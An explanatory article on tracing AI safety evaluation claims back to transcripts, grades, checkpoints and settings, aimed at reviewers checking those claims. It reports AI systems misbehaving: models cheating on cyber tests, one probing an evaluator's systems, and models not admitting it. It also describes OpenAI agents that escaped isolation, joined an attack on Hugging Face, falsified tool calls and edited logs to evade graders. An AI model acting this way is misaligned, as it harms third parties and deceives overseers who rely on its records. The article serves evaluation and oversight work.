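# The raw evidence behind an AI safety evaluation claim

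## From a safety claim back to the data behind it

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure what a model can do, or tends to do, so that somebody can judge a risk. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network or give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The developer publishes the results in a model report, also called a system card. The developer also uses the results to make an evaluation claim, for example that the model falls below a danger threshold, and this claim may then support a decision to release the model.

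Readers of a model report usually get the claim and a percentage or two. The claim comes from a much larger set of records, the raw evidence, which includes what the model wrote in each attempt, the software that ran the test, the scores and the settings. Anyone who wants to check the claim has to work back through these records, so it helps to know how they led to it.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the simplest kind of evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to the output. In older designs, the whole test was one question and one answer. Many tests for dangerous abilities now involve agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line and so produce far more data to check.

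### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know whether its new model can attack computer networks. It gives the model 10 attempts, or runs, at each of 40 tasks, and the model succeeds in 60 of the 400 runs. In the model report, the developer gives a success rate of 15% and a danger threshold of 25%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

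### The steps from model to claim

Testing starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The testers also fix the sampling settings, such as the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A company saves many checkpoints of one model, so a product name in a report doesn't show which one the testers used. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to attach a scope statement to every safety claim. The statement would specify whether they tested a training checkpoint, a launch candidate, a version with its refusals relaxed or the system that customers use. The version matters because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail hacking tasks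 that it could otherwise do.

The next step is choosing tasks to stand in for attacks on real networks, which testers cannot carry out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose them for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It starts with a risk model (a kind of attacker, a kind of harm and a target) and derives proxy tasks from it, typically capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. This step hides anything that real attacks require and the exercises don't. It also hides faults in the tasks. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model never passes a task over many attempts, the task is most often broken. If 16 of the 40 invented tasks were impossible to solve, the 60 successes would come from 240 valid runs, and the rate would be 25%, which is no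 longer below the threshold.

The harness is the software that presents each task to the model, runs the model's commands and records what happens. Testers also give the model a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let it act as an agent. If a tool crashes or a time limit is too short, the run fails, and that failure looks the same in the score as one caused by a lack of ability.

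Each run leaves a transcript, the fullest record of the run, which contains the instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool results. The invented test has 400 transcripts. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends, and the transcript may not show that state accurately. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

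A grader, which may be code, a person or another model, then reduces all this to success or failure, and most of the information is lost. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task that asked an agent to search for the shortest sorting network on 16 inputs, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The agent wrote out a 60-comparison solution that was already public and got full reward, and only the transcript shows that it did no search. A score can also understate what a model did. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. In a test of dangerous abilities, a run counts as zero whether the model refused or tried and got stuck.

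The grades go into a score table, which here has 40 rows of 10 marks. Records this detailed are usually called *item-level data*, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding them after computing the averages.

The invented table averages to the headline figure of 15%, but that average doesn't show how the successes were spread across tasks. The model might have solved six tasks every time and the other 34 never, or it might have solved all 40 at least once. An attacker with ten tries per target would get into 15% of the targets in the first case and all of them in the second. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports real data with a similar problem. Researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared scores across 32 pairings of model and benchmark. The average score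 typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions typically changed by nearly seven.

The 25% threshold comes from outside the test. Goemans and colleagues argue that a threshold should mark the point at which the model would raise one class of attacker to the level of the next, such as a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Setting it properly requires data on how such people perform on the same tasks unaided. A reader who sees only "15%, below 25%" cannot tell whether anyone collected that data.

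The last step is from the comparison to the claim. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what it means to be capable at the task, and that evaluators mostly don't state their theory. Reynolds adds that sound findings may not together support the claim drawn from them. In his example, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts. Neither study measured omissions, so one memo in five could still omit a controlling case.

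### Why "raw" is relative

People who ask for the raw data can mean different things. A statistician can analyze the 400 marks from the invented test as raw data. Someone who doubts the grading considers those marks processed and wants the transcripts. Someone who doubts the harness considers the transcripts processed too, because they contain only what the harness recorded.

A release can therefore provide plenty of data at one level and none at the next. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model pipeline, comes with files from which a reader can recompute the metrics and confidence intervals. It withholds the prompts and the model's responses, so it claims only that others can reproduce the analysis. Reynolds sensibly proposes that a source report should keep the level of detail that a later claim will need. His list includes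 item identifiers, outputs and scores for each item, prompts and tool conditions, repeated responses, the scorer's decisions and the model build. He accepts that secure access or independent auditors can take the place of publication.

### Four ways to recheck a result

Researchers use the terms for rechecking results inconsistently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, define replicability as getting the same results from the same data, code and model, and reproducibility as getting similar findings from the same model on new data. They note that some disciplines swap the two words. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, reserves "reproducibility" for a different team using the same procedure and measuring system. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial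 LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the Association's definitions of both terms, finds that repeat studies of commercial models fit neither, and uses the words interchangeably. This section uses four plain verbs instead.

| Way to recheck | What the reviewer does | Records needed | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Redoes the statistics | Score of every run with its task, list of excluded runs, rule for averaging, threshold | Wrong arithmetic, a misleading average, missing runs |
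| Regrade | Scores the stored outputs again | Transcripts and final states, task statements, reference answers, grading code or rubric, original grades | False successes and false failures |
| Rerun | Repeats the test | Access to the checkpoint, sampling settings, tasks, harness, scaffold, grading code | Lucky or unlucky draws, undisclosed test conditions |
| Re-elicit | Repeats the test with more effort to draw out the model's ability | Everything for a rerun, the record of what the testers tried, and permission to change prompts and tools or train the model further | Too little effort in the original test |

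Recomputing results from stored responses is easy and exact, unlike rerunning the models. For example, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) is based on 320 calls to two fixed versions of commercial models, whose output was partly random. A reader can reproduce every result to the last digit from the stored responses, but nobody can regenerate the same responses.

Regrading matters most when a model did the grading. Vishwarupe and colleagues include a made-up submission in which the grading model's labels differ from the human majority's on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts. The submitters did not account for that error when comparing their result with the threshold. Accounting for it is easy in the network-attack example, where 8% of the 400 runs is 32. If all 32 were successes that the grader missed, there would be 92 successes, a rate of 23%. The claim would still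 hold, but narrowly, and with a 10% error rate it could fail.

A rerun is unlikely to match the original run for run. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat one pass through a test as a single draw from a distribution, and count a replication as successful when it recovers the same distribution. A second pass with 68 successes would not contradict the developer's 60. A hundred would be very hard to explain by chance, and a reviewer would ask what had changed in the model or the set-up.

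### "It can" and "it cannot"

How much rechecking a claim needs depends heavily on whether the claim is that a model can do something or that it can't. One good transcript may be enough to show that it can, provided the success is genuine, unlike the copied answer in the sorting network case. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what the model can do. The invented developer has 60 such demonstrations in its files, even though the report presents the result as reassurance.

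To show that a model cannot do something, or cannot do it more than a quarter of the time, testers must also show that they tried hard enough to get its best performance, an effort called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example. On a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows it met (memory errors that an attacker can exploit). With a new scaffold, other researchers got the same model to exploit 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A report that gave the 5% figure would have been accurate but would have badly misled readers about what the model could do.

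Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on ability. Others think a claim of inability can be credible. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguing that AI systems are safe, requires that the model fail the proxy tasks even after training aimed at those tasks, and that such training reliably bring out the ability if the model has it. Goemans and colleagues want testers to document their elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. They also recommend conservative thresholds to leave room for what the testers missed.

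The two camps disagree less about misuse than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart grant that for misuse by humans, testers need only outdo the likely attackers, not find everything the model could do. So "the model cannot" is shorthand for "people of a certain skill, with certain tools and a certain budget, will not get it to". The evidence for that lies largely in the record of what the testers tried, and score tables can't supply it. Barnett and Thiergart don't grant the same for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no tester found.

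### The most consequential claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, sort safety claims into five types and list what a reviewer would need for each. This is a condensed version of their scheme.

| Claim type | Example | Records needed to evaluate it | What developers typically leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public benchmark | Prompts, grading protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
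| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training configuration, reward model, evaluation pipeline, base checkpoint | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to talk it round | The attempts, the written principles used in training, rubric, checkpoint | The attempts and the rubric |
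| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methodology, qualifications of raters, scoring criteria | A clear methodology, access for outsiders |

They argue more broadly that the more depends on a claim, the less of its evidence is disclosed. A routine image-recognition result, on which little depends, comes with code, weights and a fixed test set. A safety score is reported as a summary statistic, and a red-team finding is described without a protocol. A conclusion about systemic risk comes with almost nothing a reader could trace. They call this the "evidential inversion", and their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. The release included a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations, but key parts of the risk report remained redacted and much of the capability testing relied on internal methods.

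It is plausible that claims become less reproducible as their stakes rise, but the evidence is limited. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards* is a position paper, and its rankings of consequence and reproducibility are Vishwarupe and colleagues' own judgement. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, where the average score was 40 out of 100, but that index grades companies, so it cannot show this pattern across claims. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation, because prompts about weapons are more dangerous to publish than pictures of dogs. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and propose confidential review for such material and a weaker claim where even that is impossible.

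Their table also has no row for the model's outputs or the score of each run. The lists mostly cover what a reviewer needs to rerun a test, and their made-up example of a confidential submission adds scores for each prompt but no responses. A reviewer with that package could recompute the result and, with access to the checkpoint, repeat the test, but could not regrade the original answers.

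## Transcripts and run logs

With transcripts, evaluators can regrade runs and see why some failed. Evaluators who have gone back to read their own transcripts have found reasons to think their scores could be too high or too low.

### What a complete transcript holds

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loop its test agents run in. A system message sets out the agent's role, and a user message gives the task. The model replies with any of reasoning text, commentary and a tool call, such as a shell command. The software runs the command and returns the output in a tool message, and the loop repeats until the run ends. If the model replies without calling a tool, the software inserts a message telling it to continue. On later turns, the software gives the model its earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning, so a log of only the model's input will omit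 the reasoning.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and task text | The instructions the model had, including any rule it later broke |
| Every model message | What the model tried, claimed and gave up on |
| Reasoning text, where the developer keeps it | Why the model took a step, and whether it noticed a forbidden shortcut |
| Tool calls and their full results | What the model did and what came back |
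| Errors | Crashes, missing programs and time-outs |
| Timestamps | The order of events, stalled tools, overlap between runs |
| Token counts | How much text the model read and wrote, and whether it used its reasoning allowance |
| Stop reason | Whether the run ended in success, a crash or an exhausted budget |

Token counts and stop reasons help explain a score. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but its token counts showed that one developer's models barely reasoned at all, which the scores would not have revealed. Stop reasons matter because AISI ended a run when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the most text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Only the first is a success, and running out of budget is weaker evidence of inability than running out of ideas.

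Even a forthcoming evaluator may withhold something. AISI describes its 144-word system prompt but doesn't print it, because it thinks publishing it would pose a small risk to future tests. File formats for evaluation logs differ in which fields they require.

### Failures that aren't inability

AISI's study tested agents built on nine models that two unnamed developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each agent made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. AISI's main measure was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the newest model from each developer reached 55%. Staff then read some of the failed runs, used a program to measure message lengths and count tool calls, searched for key phrases, and had another model look for particular statements.

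The worst problem was refusal. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, had about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some form of apology for not complying. B4 typed most of these apologies into the flag submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

If the model refused 30% of the 400 runs in the invented network-attack test, its 60 successes would come from 280 real attempts, a success rate of 21% rather than 15%. The effect on a best-of-ten figure like AISI's depends on how the refusals are spread across tasks. If they are spread evenly, each task still gets about seven real attempts, and the figure may barely change. If the model always refuses the same 30% of tasks, the test provides no evidence about those tasks.

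Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about a violation of the developer's usage policy. A pass rate recorded with such safeguards on describes what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but it can understate what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. B5 was one of the two models that solved 55% of the tasks, so that figure is best read as a lower bound.

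The official summary of the same work, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, gives different numbers. It reports that one agent refused in 10% of attempts and another triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%, and it omits B4's much higher refusal rate. The two accounts come from the same institute but differ on which model did what. The full study gives the search phrase, so anyone with the transcripts could resolve the discrepancy in minutes.

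Other models gave up. On ten tasks that no model solved, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do next. Another model, A1, wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend". The pass rate of a model that gives up partly measures how long it keeps trying under a particular prompt, and a different prompt might have kept it working.

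The testers bear more responsibility for missing tool calls. AISI told its agents to call a tool on every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of their messages, and two agents were below 50% according to the summary. Each lapse triggered another automatic message, which used up budget and cluttered the model's context. AISI thinks changes to the prompts might raise these rates, in which case some of the failures came from a poor fit between model and scaffold.

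All of these faults make a model look weaker than it is, so they could lead evaluators to claim wrongly that it falls below a threshold. AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so nobody knows how many more tasks the models would have solved. It recommends that evaluators publish the results of checks like these next to their scores.

### Successes that aren't ability

Reading transcripts can also lower a score. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built to search its past transcripts for cheating. The tool gives a reviewing model the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The reviewer returns any that match, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification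 and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models do this, and CAISI counts a detection when their average confidence is at least 5.

The search exposed faults in CAISI's own tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI had never told models that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs online for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting, and CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. After researchers found that agents could exploit the version history in SWE-bench's code repositories, members of the public went back through the logs posted on the benchmark's leaderboard to see how much the loophole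 had affected earlier results.

NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, argues that the model's intent doesn't matter for measurement. A run that succeeds by an unintended route doesn't measure what the evaluator set out to measure, and counting it as a success penalizes models that follow the instructions more closely. For a claim of low ability, counting these successes is usually conservative, because removing them lowers the success rate. But a model that looked up a flag might have been able to find it by the intended route, so such a run isn't evidence of inability, and evaluators differ on how to count it.

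Cheating is common enough that a reviewer should expect to find some. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs. A configuration mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI found these cases with a monitoring model and calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. It also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results include cheating. Asking the models could not replace this review, because they didn't reliably admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

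### Reasoning text

Many recent models write out reasoning before they act. This text can help show whether a model failed on purpose, which is often unclear from its actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions to gain confidence that the monitoring results weren't misleading.

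Evaluators can't examine a model's reasoning if the developer deletes or withholds it. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

Summaries can also hide ambiguity in the raw text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a group of OpenAI agents that attacked another company. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw snippets of reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the parts it wasn't sure it had understood. It left out one passage because a paraphrase would have suggested more precision than METR had. A reader of the raw text could have seen the ambiguity and formed a view. Summaries written by a model have the same weakness, and they usually don't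 mark the doubtful parts.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning may not reveal cheating. In AISI's cheating study, models often took a forbidden step without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for each action how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reasoning that discusses a cheat is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

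### Reading by hand and reading by model

Evaluators still use human review as the standard for checking other methods, but it is slow. If each of AISI's 6,390 transcripts ran to 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or two working years. AISI reviewed by hand only failed runs from ten tasks, and it concedes that it should have had a stricter protocol. The hand review was useful mainly for showing staff what to search for.

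Simple text searches take little compute and are exact, but they only find what somebody thought to look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes one that checks tool outputs for "command not found" errors, which show that a hacking task lacked a program the agent needed. It also includes two scanners that use a language model, one to find full and partial refusals and one to find signs that the model suspected a test. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and others that recommends designing and validating such scanners in repeated rounds.

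AISI's own scanner showed GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether the message contained a given statement, which worked better than showing it whole transcripts. Asking one question about 90 failed runs cost about £30, so asking one about all 6,390 would cost at most about £2,100. That is affordable, but the answers may not be accurate enough.

Measured error rates vary a lot with the material:

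- *EvilGenie* (2025) tested judges on contest programming problems, where cheating is fairly easy to recognize. On the unambiguous problems GPT-5 made one false accusation and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. Many judges did miss cases on a problem with a faulty test, and the paper cites work in which judges did substantially worse on larger code bases.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the same runs of machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. They agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a set of cases that humans labeled, chosen to be difficult, each judge matched the human label in only 19 of 25.
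- *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as the judge for one scanner. One often failed to produce valid output, another never gave satisfactory results, and the third did well enough to use.

A high agreement rate can make judges look more reliable than they are. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. On *BAITBENCH*'s hardest type of task, the judges agreed 86.4% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.52. Solving for c gives about 72%, so chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Two judges can also make the same mistake. In the human-labeled set, both gave the same verdict on 23 cases, and people disagreed with 5 of those verdicts. The sample was deliberately hard, so these results don't estimate ordinary accuracy, but they do show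 that a second judge is a limited safeguard.

When cheating is rare, most of the runs a scanner flags may be clean. Suppose 1% of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a scanner catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It will flag 9 real cheats and about 50 clean runs. That's tolerable if a person then reads the 59 flagged transcripts, but not if the scanner's count goes straight into a model report. CAISI deliberately started with overzealous reviewers and then reduced their false positives. It also found that telling reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. Tools such as *Transect* (2026) make human review easier by condensing a long transcript into an account with links to the source passages.

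A developer's statement that it "reviewed transcripts for cheating" needs its own evidence. A reviewer would want to know which model read the transcripts, how many it read, what prompt it was given, and how its labels compared with human labels.

### How many transcripts to read

Sometimes a reviewer can get only a sample of the transcripts. If a fault affects a share p of runs and the reviewer draws n transcripts at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing a faulty run, this must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

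| Share of runs with the fault | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that five transcripts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 17% |
| 10% | 29 | 59% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of five transcripts per evaluation. Reading five would probably reveal a problem as large as B4's refusals, but would usually miss a fault that occurs in one run out of ten and almost always miss occasional cheating. Spot checks are a poor way to look for rare behavior, which is CAISI's main argument for automated review.

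The formula assumes a large pool of runs. In the invented test of 400 runs, a 1% fault would appear in four, and the reviewer would need 211 transcripts rather than 299, which is still more than half of the pool. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the fault whenever it appears. A reviewer who notices it only half the time needs 59 transcripts instead of 29 to catch a 10% fault. Even after 100 random transcripts with no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

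Most importantly, the transcripts must be drawn at random from the complete list. If the developer picks them, the calculation doesn't apply. Excerpts in a model report can show that a behavior occurred, but they can't show how often it occurred or rule out other behaviors.

### Outsiders working from logs

METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI shows how these principles hold up in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack software through a specified vulnerability. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on August 26.

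METR worked mainly from a dump of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and from transcripts with raw reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR couldn't tell how much was missing.

METR tested this by taking 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find who wrote only three of them in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its own larger check suggested that METR's set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

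The same test went far better on the resulting set of about 1,300 transcripts. METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. With one miss in 100, the lower bound on coverage is about 95%, at 95% confidence. METR believes the set covers well over 95% of agents but only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts lack small stretches. METR learned only with the fuller set that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own transcripts.

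The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. METR estimated these by interpolating between moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a date command. When METR hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

Three researchers couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. The agents made twelve passes over the transcripts, looking for one kind of behavior each time, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. The researchers read selected passages themselves. The agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data behind a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The reviewing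 agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a malicious code change with an innocent-looking label was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that its reviewing agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

The falsified tool calls are the most awkward finding for anyone who relies on transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that don't match what ran. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and METR can't exclude subtler cases. Agents also edited log files they could access, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR saw, which a separate mechanism had recorded.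 Keeping the recorder out of the agents' reach is evidently worth doing, though here it didn't protect the tool results themselves.

METR lacked the data to answer some questions. It doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12, and it can't rule out successful edits to the logs after July 13, when its assigned period ended. Its agreement with OpenAI left other questions out of scope, such as whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting the report.

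METR also couldn't test its explanations by experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and ended access even for its own researchers. METR's team could read what the agents had done but couldn't change a prompt or a task and run them again.

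## The checkpoint, sampling settings and serving conditions

A reviewer can run a tested model only if it still exists, unlike the one in METR's investigation, and the developer allows it. The reviewer then has to find the version the testers used and recreate the conditions they ran it under.

### Identifying the checkpoint

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulated attack, which the earlier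 checkpoint had never completed, in 3 of 10.

Both sets of results are for "Claude Mythos Preview", but they come from different checkpoints. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, which matches one checkpoint's result and is half the other's. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so AISI's first published result was for a different version from theirs.

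With only ten runs per checkpoint, chance alone would put the newer one at least three successes ahead about one time in eight if the two were equally able. The result on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI treats it as real. More runs of both checkpoints would settle whether it is, but only for someone who can tell the checkpoints apart.

Developers can identify a checkpoint with a version name, a date or a cryptographic hash. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared format and database for evaluation results, and ask contributors to copy the exact model name that the developer's interface uses. Some names include a date (gpt-4o-2024-11-20) and others don't (gemini-2.5-pro). The developer decides which weights a name refers to, even when the name includes a date.

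A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, in this case the model's weights, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. A developer could publish the hash on the day of the test without revealing the weights, and an auditor with access to the file could recompute it later to check that it matches. The hash covers only the stored file, so it doesn't show which system prompt the server added, whether a filter screened the requests, or whether the server rounded the weights to save memory.

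Outside researchers usually can't identify the exact checkpoint of a commercial model. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well four AI agents could reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. They name the exact checkpoint for the three models they ran on their own computers. For the fourth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, they can give only the identifier that Meta's interface accepts.

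### With and without safeguards

A checkpoint is also only part of what a customer uses. The system prompt and any filters that block requests or replies can change the result of a test for dangerous abilities, so testers often remove them. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards that ship with its released models. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but a reviewer who repeats the test through the public service may get a much lower score even if the original test had no mistakes.

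Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from tests with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by persuading the model to comply, retraining it or stealing its weights, while tests with safeguards show whether the protections work. A weak model can look safe in both, so neither test shows whether the same protections would hold on a stronger successor.

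Bowen and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates the argument with four older models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they substituted chemistry questions from a benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge, which are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied.

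| Model | Accuracy on the mild questions | Compliance with the dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If we looked only at accuracy, o1 and GPT-4o would seem equally worrying. Compliance alone would not separate o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 could give much more useful information to someone who got past its safeguards. The mild questions are a weak substitute for testing an unrestricted model, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety evaluation.

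A reviewer also needs to know how the testers removed the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. A version that still refuses one request in ten would score differently from one that never refuses.

### Settings that move a score

Evaluators choose many settings besides the model, and published results often omit them.

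| Setting | What it controls | How it can move a score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How random the choice of each token is | Up or down, depending on the model |
| Top-p | Limits the choice to the likeliest tokens, whose probabilities add up to p | A low value removes unusual continuations, including the occasional good one |
| Seed | The starting point for the random draws | Changes which runs succeed, but not the average over many runs |
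| Token limit | The most text allowed per reply or per run | Cuts off runs that might have succeeded |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers or acts | Low effort tends to hurt on hard tasks |
| Context handling | What the software deletes or summarizes when a conversation grows too long | The agent can lose a password it found earlier |
| Time limit | How long a command or a run may take | A slow server or machine turns solvable tasks into failures |
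| Serving provider | Whose computers and software run the model | Providers format prompts differently and may compress the weights |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the computer uses for each number | Rounding changes some tokens, and heavy compression can make the model worse |

Temperature can change a model's score substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its developers' suggested temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its suggested temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to make the test repeatable would have understated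 DeepSWE-preview's score by about a third.

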